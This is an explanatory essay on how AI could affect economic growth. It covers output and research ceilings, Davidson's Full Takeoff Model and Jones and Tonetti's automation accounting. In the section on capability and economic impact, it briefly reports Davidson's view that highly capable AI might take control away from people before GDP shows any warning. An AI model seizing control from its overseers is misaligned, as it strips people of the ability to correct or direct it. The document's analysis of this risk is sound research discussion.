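Better chips and better algorithms increase the supply of AI labour, C. But near the output ceiling, AI labour is no longer scarce, so adding more hardly raises GDP. Similarly, a building firm with one crane and a thousand architects would gain almost nothing from having a million architects. Faster AI research therefore produces lasting economic growth only if it also raises the output ceiling.

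### Where output growth comes from

Take the production function Y = A·F(K, L+C), with a constant human workforce L. To avoid counting chips twice, treat them as part of AI labour and not as part of capital K. Output growth is then the sum of three terms:

g_Y = g_A + s_K·g_K + η·g_C

Here g_A, g_K and g_C are the growth rates of general technology, capital and AI labour, and s_K is capital's share of income. η is the elasticity of output to AI labour, the percentage by which output rises when AI labour rises by 1%. In competitive markets, η equals AI labour's share of income.

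When σ is below 1, η eventually falls towards zero. Jones and Tonetti show that an input's share of income equals (effective input ÷ output)^((σ−1)/σ), where effective input is quantity times productivity. At σ = 0.6, the exponent is −2/3, so once AI systems do nearly all the labour, a thousandfold increase in AI labour relative to output reduces its share of income by a factor of 100.

Suppose AI labour grows by 300% a year, continuously compounded (about twentyfold), and η starts at 0.02. AI labour then initially adds 3 × 0.02, or 6 percentage points, to annual output growth. With σ at 0.6, η falls to 0.003 by the end of the year, so the twentyfold increase raises output by only 2.7% in total. Any further increase in AI labour, however large, can raise output by only another 0.4%. If σ were 1, η would stay at 0.02 and AI labour would add 6 points to growth every year.

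With technology and capital fixed, faster AI research therefore brings output to its ceiling sooner but does not raise the ceiling.

### Three routes to a higher ceiling

Research can raise the ceiling on output in three ways, each of which requires more than AI research: improving general technology, improving the machines that do the scarce tasks, or automating more tasks.

General technology includes better crops, catalysts, medicines and ways of running a hospital. A 10% improvement in it raises output by 10% whichever input is scarce, so the limit that a scarce input places on output also rises by 10%. AI can speed up the thinking behind these improvements, but researchers still need field trials, patients and laboratories. Trammell and Korinek add that some knowledge comes only from doing things in the real economy. If research needs that knowledge, even a huge number of AI researchers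 would eventually have to wait for the economy to produce more of it.

Ideas for the economy as a whole also get harder to find much faster than ideas for software. An economy-wide r of one third means β is 3 when λ is 1. Suppose general technology grows by 1% a year, and research then becomes ten times as fast, with research effort constant from then on. Growth jumps to 10%, falls to 4% after five years, and returns to 1% after 30. By then technology is 2.15 times as productive as at the start, compared with 1.35 times if growth had stayed at 1%.

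The gain is much smaller if AI increases research effort only by making the economy richer. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this case by treating research spending as a given share of GDP. In its most extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is about 32% higher than it would be without AI. If it stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10% larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger. The paper describes this as probably a lower bound, because its model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

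Better or cheaper machines raise the ceiling when machines are the scarce input. In the earlier example with σ at 0.6 and abundant AI labour, capital grew by 21% a year. If research halved the cost of machines, the same savings would buy twice as many, and capital would grow by 48% a year. Because machines help to build more machines, a single improvement can raise the growth rate for as long as machines stay scarce and people keep investing. If the improvements continue, growth accelerates. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

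AI research can supply the software that controls such robots, but someone still has to make their motors, sensors and batteries, and build the factories, mines and power stations needed to produce them. Better machines also help much less if the scarce input is work that only people can do.

Automating more tasks shrinks the part of the economy that stays scarce. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, unlimited output of tasks that account for a third of costs multiplied GDP by 1.5. If those tasks account for two thirds of costs, GDP is multiplied by 3, and if they account for 95%, it is multiplied by 20. The largest gains therefore come from automating the last tasks, which is why Charles Jones expects those gains to arrive late.

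Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Moving a task from a person to a machine brings almost no gain at the time, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. The 87% estimate depends on a list of automated tasks that Jones and Tonetti got by questioning ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

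An AI system that can do a task raises productivity only if it is used. Korinek and colleagues multiply three quantities: the share of tasks that AI affects, how often firms use it for those tasks, and how much it saves each time. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30% of the work people do, firms use it 40% of the time, and it cuts costs by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60% of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. AI research can increase the share of tasks affected and the savings on each, but how often firms use AI depends on the firms themselves, regulators and customers.

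Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) links the share of tasks automated to the growth rate. In his model, growth is 2% a year before AI, 7.7% once machines do half the work people did at the start, 12.1% at three quarters, and 18% at full automation. He allows 15 years for the transition. He thinks AI research and software-based industries could change within a few years, but expects construction, power, factories, logistics and regulation to take about another decade.

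These growth rates are probably too high for partial automation. Latham-Proença sets σ between tasks to 1, so no task imposes a ceiling, and he assumes a smooth path between the two end points. He also takes the 18% from another model, in which people invest 56% of output.

### Automating production or research alone

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

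Once machines do all the work, the economy can grow rapidly just by accumulating more of them, as in the earlier example. When technology also improves, capital magnifies the effect on output, because a richer economy invests more. With capital's share of income at 33%, each percentage point of technology growth leads to about 1.5 points of output growth in the long run. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources receive 5% of income and machines almost all the rest, so that each point of technology growth leads to 20 points of output growth.

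If machines do only the research, people are still essential to production, and research still has diminishing returns. With r at one third and a population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. With a constant population, technology would not keep growing exponentially.

The result for automating research is less certain than the result for automating production. Growth could become explosive if the returns to automated research are as high as past returns in hardware and software. Even with low returns, progress could be fast for a long time, because information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US GDP and research could use far more of this equipment. Faster research could also lead to machines that automate production sooner, which would make a temporary acceleration permanent.

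Commercial incentives could prevent faster research from raising growth. A company profits from a better product only until a competitor improves on it. If AI shortens that period enough, companies have less reason to invest in research. Trammell and Korinek cite one model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. The argument applies less to research that governments or universities pay for.

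### Double bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck," in which the slowest tasks hold back progress in each field and the slowest fields then hold back the whole economy.

Suppose AI raises technology growth from 1% to 10% a year in half of the economy, while the need for physical experiments keeps it at 1% in the other half. The two halves start out the same size, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, and workers and capital move freely between them. Overall growth starts at 5.5%, the average of the two. Spending then shifts toward the slow half, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease, and growth falls to 3.6% after 20 years and 1.9% after 50.

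Growth would stay at 10% only if research sped up tenfold in nearly every field. Jones makes a similar point about health. People depend on many organs, so a cure for heart disease adds fewer years to life if cancer and dementia remain as common as before.

### Four combinations of ceilings

Either ceiling can be tight or loose, which gives four combinations. The simulation below is a simplified example, not a forecast. It uses these assumptions:

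- **Output:** AI systems can do any job and start out doing a tenth of all labour. Capital has a weight of 0.4. σ is 0.5 when the output ceiling is tight and 1 when it is loose.
- **Research:** The pace of research immediately rises to its ceiling, which is twice the current pace when tight and ten times when loose. Research effort then stays constant.
- **Technology:** Software efficiency initially grows by 110% a year with β at 1, and general technology by 1% a year with β at 3. λ is 1 for both.
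- **Fixed inputs:** Capital, the stock of chips and the human workforce do not change.

All levels in the table are multiples of their starting values, and software efficiency stands in for AI capability. If M is the research multiple (2 or 10), then after t years software efficiency is 1 + 1.1Mt, the productivity of general technology is (1 + 0.03Mt)^(1/3), and total labour is 0.9 plus 0.1 times software efficiency.

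| | Tight output ceiling | Loose output ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight research-rate ceiling** | AI capability: 3.2 after 1 year, 23 after 10. GDP: 1.14 after 1 year, 2.0 after 10, then growing at 3.4% a year | AI capability: 3.2 after 1 year, 23 after 10. GDP: 1.15 after 1 year, 2.4 after 10, then growing at 5.4% a year |
| **Loose research-rate ceiling** | AI capability: 12 after 1 year, 111 after 10. GDP: 1.59 after 1 year, 3.5 after 10, then growing at 3.5% a year | AI capability: 12 after 1 year, 111 after 10. GDP: 1.70 after 1 year, 7.1 after 10, then growing at 8.0% a year |

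When the output ceiling is tight, faster research makes the economy larger but hardly affects how fast it is growing ten years later. After ten years, GDP is 1.8 times as high with the loose research ceiling as with the tight one, but the growth rates are 3.5% and 3.4%. By then, most of the growth in the faster case comes from general technology. If AI research alone sped up tenfold, and general technology kept growing at 1%, GDP after ten years would be just 2.5 times its starting level and would be growing at 2%.

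When the ceiling on output is high and the ceiling on research is low, the economy gains most from running more copies of the AI it already has. Doubling the stock of chips after ten years would raise GDP by 38%, not counting any effect on research. If the ceilings were reversed, the same doubling would raise GDP by only 6%, because AI labour would already be plentiful.

The first-year jumps are unrealistically large because the simulation assumes that firms adopt every improvement immediately. The simulation also holds capital fixed, which understates the gains in later years. A richer economy would build more machines, which would raise GDP further in all four cases, most of all where both ceilings are loose.

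### Whether GDP misses the gains

GDP could grow slowly even with very capable AI and a high output ceiling, because firms may take years to adopt AI or statisticians may fail to count what it produces.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI output economic statistics could be missing. They calculate the computing power of US data centres from their electricity use, then adjust for quality using the price of AI services at a fixed level of benchmark performance, which falls by about 94% a year. In 2025, computing power grew by 214% and quality-adjusted AI output by about 2,270%. In dollar terms, the AI sector contributed only about $250 billion, less than 1% of US GDP.

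If all the quality improvements had passed directly into final goods and services, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound. A higher benchmark score does not necessarily make an AI system that much more useful, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Korinek and McKelvey also had to assume how companies divide computing power between training and serving users.

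Earlier research tested whether measurement errors explained slow productivity growth in the internet era, and found that the errors were real but too small to account for it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion and do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough to matter much for GDP today. They think this could change because computers and the internet made people more productive, whereas AI may replace them. Once customers compare the price of AI with human wages instead of with the price of last year's AI, its price may stop falling so fast, and growth in AI output could then raise GDP much more.

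However, better statistics would not remove an output ceiling. If extra AI workers add little because there are too few machines for them to use, an accurate measure of GDP would show a small gain. GDP is also not a good measure of how capable AI has become. Trammell and Korinek caution that if only software research accelerates, the economic data may give very little warning.

### What early data would look like

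The pace of AI progress on a given amount of computing power is the most direct evidence about the research-rate ceiling. If the ceiling is loose, AI should progress faster than the growth in chips can explain, as METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest it has. If the ceiling is also loose outside AI, other sciences should speed up too. *Transformative AI*, Korinek's (2026) talk at the Bank of England, lists faster science as a later sign of take-off, along with a falling value of cognitive work, robots that build robots, and rapid economic growth. His early signs are money, chips and talent flowing into AI and rapid gains in capability. These could appear under any of the four combinations.

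Evidence about the output ceiling takes longer to arrive. In the simulation, AI labour's share of income changes as follows:

| Research-rate ceiling | Output ceiling | Start | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Tight | 6% | 14% | 24% | 23% |
| Tight | Loose | 6% | 16% | 34% | 43% |
| Loose | Tight | 6% | 24% | 16% | 10% |
| Loose | Loose | 6% | 34% | 52% | 56% |

AI's share of the economy rises at first in every case, because AI is taking over work from people. With a tight output ceiling it later falls, and it falls sooner if research is fast. The share of income paid to computers followed a similar path. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector's value in money terms grew by about 145% in 2025, far faster than GDP, so its share is still rising, which is compatible with either output ceiling. Their estimate is also a limited guide to what customers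 think AI is worth, because they derive AI revenue from the cost of computing instead of observing it.

Wages may give an earlier indication. If human work that AI can't do becomes the scarce input, wages for it should rise relative to wages for work that AI can do. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. But the scenario leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could increase the supply of physical work and hold down those wages.

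Trammell and Korinek found no sign of an economic take-off in data up to 2025. Growth had not risen, capital and labour were still complements, and there was little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computers that machines were driving faster growth. Korinek and colleagues note that the small effects on jobs so far fit both their modest scenario and the start of their extreme one. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

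## A model in which output is more tightly limited than research

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines a low output ceiling with a high research-rate ceiling. He published it in 2023 to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it, a period he calls *takeoff*. Cognitive work includes everything someone could do remotely and the thinking in physical jobs. For a plumber, that thinking includes finding the fault, choosing a repair and deciding how to move at each moment. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where readers can change the assumptions.

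### From training runs to output and research

At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the world's largest training run, which determines which tasks AI can do. Effective compute is the product of the efficiency of AI software, the computation that a dollar buys, and the money spent on the run. In Davidson's best guess, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks once a training run is equivalent to 10^32 arithmetic operations using the algorithms of 2020, and all of them at 10^36. He calls this ten-thousandfold difference the *effective FLOP gap*. AI automates a task only if there are also enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

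Three CES functions then combine capital, human labour and AI labour, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Hardware research makes computation cheaper, and software research lets AI do more with the same amount of it. Higher output funds more capital and larger training runs. AI can then do more tasks, and the cycle repeats faster.

Investment decisions also speed up the cycle. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can do about 6% of cognitive tasks. Human labour and capital in hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

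Output affects AI research mainly through budgets. If AI raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on training runs also grows 4 percentage points faster. Davidson considers this conservative, since companies would probably use AI to make chips before using it for most other things.

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, human labour and total factor productivity follow paths set outside the model, so AI does not affect them. In the model, AI can therefore improve chips and algorithms but not crops, medicines or building methods. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that including general research would make takeoff faster, but perhaps not by much, because faster research takes years to raise GDP. Still, the model omits one of the main ways research could raise the output ceiling.

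### The strength of the bottlenecks

Until AI can do every cognitive task, the tasks left to people limit both output and research. Davidson's best guess for ρ between cognitive tasks is −0.5 in both production and research, so σ is about 0.67. If AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x), because people move to the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour, it rises by a factor of 1/(1−x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. These figures leave out capital.

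The difference between output and research comes from capital. Davidson assumes that machines and equipment do half of the tasks in producing goods and services and 30% of the tasks in hardware research. Neither people nor AI can do these tasks, so capital still limits both output and hardware research after AI has taken over all the cognitive work.

The ceiling formula, α^(1/ρ), shows which values of ρ Davidson's figures for the ceilings imply:

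| | Capital's weight, α | Ceiling | Implied ρ | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and services (full report) | 0.5 | 4 | −0.50 | 0.67 |
| Goods and services (summary) | 0.5 | 6 | −0.39 | 0.72 |
| Hardware research | 0.3 | 100 | −0.26 | 0.79 |

Davidson's summary gives no comparable ceiling for software research, where computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.

Much of the gap between the sixfold and hundredfold ceilings comes from a small difference in σ (0.72 versus 0.79). The rest comes from capital's smaller weight in research. If hardware research had the same σ as production but kept its capital weight of 0.3, its ceiling would be about 22-fold.

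Existing estimates of σ are far too uncertain to separate 0.72 from 0.79, and none covers hardware research. Davidson calls his evidence on the capital bottleneck "weakly-relevant", and he chose values that made research less constrained than output because the thought experiment about digital minds suggested it. The difference between the two ceilings is therefore an assumption of the model, and the simulations show what would follow from it but are not evidence for it.

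Approaching the ceilings also requires enormous amounts of AI labour. The next table uses the implied values of ρ, with capital and technology fixed and AI able to do every cognitive task.

| Cognitive labour, as a multiple of its starting level | Output | Hardware research input | Pace of hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 13 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 29 | 11 |
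| 100,000 | 5.8 | 66 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 6 | 100 | 25 |

The last column adjusts for duplicated work. The model raises research input to the power λ, which is 0.7 by default, before adding it to the total research done so far. Davidson describes the hundredfold figure as a rise in research progress, but a CES function gives research input. If the figure refers to input, hardware would improve about 25 times as fast, which is still a much larger effect than the one on output.

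### Growth in the years before full automation

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the parameters from ranges that Davidson chose. The table shows the median doubling times, in years, at four points before AI can do all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
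| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Throughout, world output grows more slowly than software and hardware improve, as one would expect with a tighter ceiling. But its growth rate rises about 30-fold between the first row and the last, compared with 14-fold for software and 10-fold for hardware. One reason is that output starts out growing at only 3% a year, while software and hardware already improve by more than 20%.

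Output can also grow fast under a tight ceiling if AI labour grows quickly enough. In the last row, better software and cheaper chips alone would increase AI labour at a continuously compounded rate of roughly 580% a year. Output could then double every 0.7 years even if 1% more AI labour raised it by only 0.17%. This could not continue for long without more capital, because a sixfold rise is 2.6 doublings, which would take less than two years at that pace.

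Davidson says the figures for world output are probably too high because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. The medians in each row come from different simulation runs, so they do not together describe one possible future.

For most of takeoff, research is far from its ceiling. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. He expected it to grow about twentyfold a year during takeoff, with chips and algorithms each improving about twice as fast as before and spending growing more slowly. On these numbers, takeoff takes about three years even though research is only two or three times as fast on average.

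The output ceiling has little effect on the date of full automation. Davidson lists the seven parameters that matter most for the length of takeoff, starting with the computation required for full automation and the size of the effective FLOP gap. The sixth is how much the remaining human tasks limit research. None of the seven describes how strongly capital limits output. AI research is a small part of the economy, so its budget can grow quickly even when total output cannot.

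In the simulations, takeoff lasts a median of 2.9 years and has an 80% chance of lasting between 0.8 and 12.5 years. With every parameter at its best-guess value, it lasts about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI did not help with research or production.

### Capability and economic impact

Davidson distinguishes between how quickly AI becomes more capable and how quickly it changes the world. His main results concern capability. The model's date for full automation is when organisations could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year if they made this a priority, even if they have not yet done so.

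Economic impact can lag behind capability because of the output ceiling, as well as delays such as regulation and the time companies need to reorganise. According to the full report, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion human-level AI systems might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. If 100 billion is about 30 times the human workforce, the values of ρ above imply that this increase would raise output by 41% and hardware research input 2.6-fold.

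To measure impact, Davidson counts the years between 5% and 20% growth in world output. He also uses a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test compares successive doubling times. In Davidson's historical data, which begin in 5000 BC, no doubling was more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before. He expected AI to produce a couple that were three or four times as fast.

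He generally expected AI's impact to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, but AI systems well above human level might remove the delays, either by speeding up adoption or by taking control away from people. Much of the impact could then arrive suddenly, and GDP would be a poor warning because it might not rise noticeably until after AI had become dangerous.

### Omissions and reviewers' objections

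The model omits training data, although a shortage of it could hold back AI as much as a shortage of computing power. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* argues that text written by AI will degrade the data available on the internet and that copyright lawsuits could remove some of the remaining data. Davidson lists this omission among the model's limitations and says it could bias the results in either direction, depending on how quickly companies can produce more data.

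The same reviewer argued that automation will add less to GDP than the model predicts, leaving less money for AI research. A tight limit on output would therefore also slow research. The reviewer later accepted that investors could offset this by putting a larger share of GDP into AI. This works while AI spending is a small share of the economy, but the share cannot rise indefinitely.

The review also recommends a λ much lower than 0.7, because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's research. It calculates that a λ of 0.1 would delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter using different settings found a delay of only two or three years, and questioned whether λ should apply to all of AI's contribution. If AI automates coding and the same researchers finish their projects twice as fast, the same number of projects run at once, so there is no extra duplication. The model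 still treats this like a larger research workforce.

Davidson partly allowed for delays in using AI by narrowing the effective FLOP gap, since the time companies need to reorganise holds back weak AI more than strong AI. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that narrowing the gap is not equivalent to adding a delay. If each improvement in AI takes at least a month to put to use, growth cannot keep accelerating without limit, however narrow the gap is. To justify the shortcut, Davidson would have to argue that the delays shrink towards zero as AI improves.

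The model also assumes that people move to other work as soon as AI takes over their tasks. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and could matter a good deal if AI replaced a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He expects it to matter less in AI research, where AI is more likely to take over parts of jobs than entire ones. Investment in the model grows at rates that Davidson set by hand, rather than being chosen by companies weighing costs against expected profits. *GATE* (2025), a later model that also links computing power, algorithms and automation to economic growth, simulates investment and consumption together.

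After considering these limitations, Davidson lengthened his estimate of takeoff by about 30%. He also raised the probability that it would take less than a year by about 10 percentage points, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. His final median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

### Counterintuitive results

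Some of the model's results depend on details that have little to do with bottlenecks. Suppose the hardest tasks need a thousand times more training computation than Davidson thought, but the requirement for the easiest 20% is unchanged. In the model, AI then reaches 6% automation about two and a half years *sooner*.

The cause is a rule in the code that spaces tasks by difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the easiest tasks to the 20% point is always half the distance from 20% to 100%. Making the hardest tasks harder while the 20% point stays fixed therefore makes the easiest tasks easier. In this example, the computation needed to automate 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth of its previous level, so the wake-up in investment comes earlier. With a rule that leaves the easy tasks unchanged, takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

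Davidson defends the rule by arguing that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% point, they are probably close together below it too. That is reasonable as a general tendency. But he also wrote that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, which the rule does not allow.

A larger dispute concerns one of his main conclusions, that a slower takeoff brings full automation *earlier* if the difficulty of full automation stays the same. He reasons that in a slow takeoff, useful AI arrives well before full automation and has more time to help with research. This holds when only the effective FLOP gap changes, but whatever makes takeoff slow could also make AI less useful in research. If the research bottleneck tightens as the gap widens, with ρ between research tasks falling from −0.5 to −1.25, and developers cannot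 make up for smaller training runs by letting AI think for longer, a slower takeoff goes with later full automation.

ρ causes a further problem if automation creates new kinds of work. Davidson suggests representing new tasks that AI cannot do by lowering ρ, and including them in the computation needed for full automation. However, ρ would then stand for two things at once, how well existing tasks substitute for each other and how many new ones appear. The computation needed would also depend on the date, since more new tasks would exist in 2050 than in 2030, and the date is what the model is meant to predict.

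The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compared the exercise to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought the model was close to the best this kind of analysis could do. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. This would be a useful test of the assumptions about software and hardware, but we would learn little about the output ceiling, because AI was too small a part of the economy in those years to approach it.

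### The 2023 forecast and later evidence

The simulations gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2030. The model's documentation gives a median of 2045. Lowering the median estimate of the computation needed from about 10^36 operations to about 10^31 moved the simulated median date to 2034. The forecasts date from 2023, and some of their inputs already look too low.

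| | Davidson's assumption in 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | Doubles every 2.5 years at the recent pace | Triples every year, so doubles about every 7–8 months |
| Spending on AI chips | Doubles every 3 years after the wake-up | Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year |
| Investors wake up | When AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks | Spending surged while AI's income was still below 1% of US GDP |

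The figure for algorithms is the uncertain estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Davidson knew that most measurements showed software doubling every one to two years, but he chose a slower rate because progress towards fully general AI might be slower than progress on specific tasks. He calculated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Faster growth in spending would also bring it forward.

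World output has not accelerated. At 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years, close to the model's figure for ten years before full automation. Software that doubles every seven or eight months would fit between the rows for two years and one year before. The table's columns therefore imply contradictory distances from full automation. Some of the contradiction disappears if Davidson's starting rate for software was too low, in which case fast software progress does not mean that full automation is near.

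METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is similar to the average speed-up Davidson expected during takeoff. Google, however, had reported no overall acceleration a few weeks earlier. By Davidson's rule of thumb, automating 1% of cognitive tasks adds about $0.5 trillion a year to world GDP. Korinek and McKelvey put the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. Davidson's thresholds refer to what AI could do if organisations adapted to it, which may be far more than its income suggests.

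The model predicts that research will speed up early in takeoff while growth in output stays the same. But slow adoption would produce the same pattern even without a ceiling on output. Evidence from firms that have already reorganised around AI could help to separate the two explanations. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, these firms should be producing far more than competitors with similar buildings and equipment. If capital is the main obstacle, their gains should level off as they add AI labour.

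## A model in which research shares the economy's bottlenecks

Davidson's model gives research its own production functions, so a tight limit on output need not hold research back. In the dynamic model of Jones and Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, a fixed share of each year's output instead goes into research, and producing that output involves the same tasks and bottlenecks as producing anything else. So if output can grow only to a certain multiple of its starting level, research effort can grow only to the same multiple.

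They use the standard research equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, and ideas initially grow by 1% a year. They calculate that unlimited remote cognitive work would raise output by 18% at σ = 0.3. Research spending would also rise by 18%, so ideas would grow by 1.18% a year. In Davidson's model, by contrast, unlimited cognitive labour could multiply hardware research input a hundredfold.

The extra 0.18 points would also fade. If research spending otherwise grows by 3% a year, about half of the extra growth disappears within 20 years as ideas get harder to find, and the stock of ideas ends up about 6% larger than it would have been. This calculation leaves out the feedback that causes the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which they call the flywheel. New ideas make machines better, firms use the better machines for more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research.

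The work is still changing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a newer example from an essay Charles Jones published in summer 2026. In this example, AI replaces all cognitive labour, now taken to be half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The cost-share formula gives the same gain at σ = 0.2, and 35% at σ = 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, also gives σ as 0.2. Unless a later source is named, the figures below come from the draft of 29 March 2026, which uses σ = 0.3.

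### Accounting for past automation

Jones and Tonetti base the model on an account of past growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which they split into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement, such as better products. The gap is how much faster machines improve than people. Capital's share of income appears because the gap matters only for tasks that machines do.

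Government statistics cover TFP and income shares but not how quickly machines take over tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, all of which people could in principle do. They then asked how far machines had automated each task at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For the US private business sector, the automated share of tasks was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

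The gap between the rates at which machines and people improve can be calculated from this automation rate. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which, with σ at 0.3, added 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year, to that growth. That leaves roughly −0.1% a year for the baseline. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also studied, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

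The official statistics already remove the contribution of better education, which makes a baseline close to zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, could invert a matrix or write an essay much better than a graduate could in 1950.

They treat 3.6 as a minimum, which requires that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that long calculations tend to be easy for machines and hard for people, while the reverse is true of walking or handling objects. If machines are best at the work that people do least efficiently, firms will automate labour-intensive tasks first.

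The same accounts are used to estimate that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later TFP growth. In this scenario, the tasks that machines already did in 1950 become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of its actual 42%. Further improvements in machines then add almost nothing, and TFP growth loses about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year. The estimate assumes that machines would still have improved at their actual rates, but Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that those rates might have been different, because research would probably have shifted if firms had been unable to automate new tasks.

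### Sensitivity to the automation rate

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in private business (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap in computers (points a year) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Private-business TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

A loss above 100% means TFP would have fallen. Across this range of σ, machines improve faster than people and automation accounts for most of the growth. Halving the automation rate has a much larger effect than varying σ. The gap between the improvement rates of machines and people almost disappears in private business and becomes negative in the software industry, where people could have been improving faster than machines.

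This is a serious weakness, because the automation rate comes from a language model's judgement about past decades. The rate also depends on how the list divides up the work. If "managing a factory" counts as one task, the automated share will be higher than if it counts as ten. Jones and Tonetti argue that equal weights are correct because their productivity terms already capture how important each task is, but that does not determine where one task ends and the next begins. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its random error, but repetition would not reveal an error that the language model makes every time.

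The estimates have changed since February 2026. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk from that month, reports a gap of 5 points a year and attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Three futures for the last tasks

In the simulations, 1% more ideas makes machines about 4.1% better at every task and people 0.5% better. Tasks differ in how well suited they are to machines, and firms automate them in that order, each time machines become cheaper than people at the next one. Jones and Tonetti can fit this ordering to the past, but history does not show how hard the last tasks will be. They therefore consider three possibilities:

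| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |
| The share people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
| Machines eventually do everything | Rises to 100% | Explosive |

In the first case, the automated tasks become so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. The second case is the baseline. In the third, output depends only on machines, which can build more machines and keep improving.

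One simulation continues past patterns, using the 3.6-point gap for private business. Growth per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant 2%. The three cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years because the economy is far from automating the last tasks. Revised simulations in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides give growth rates only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

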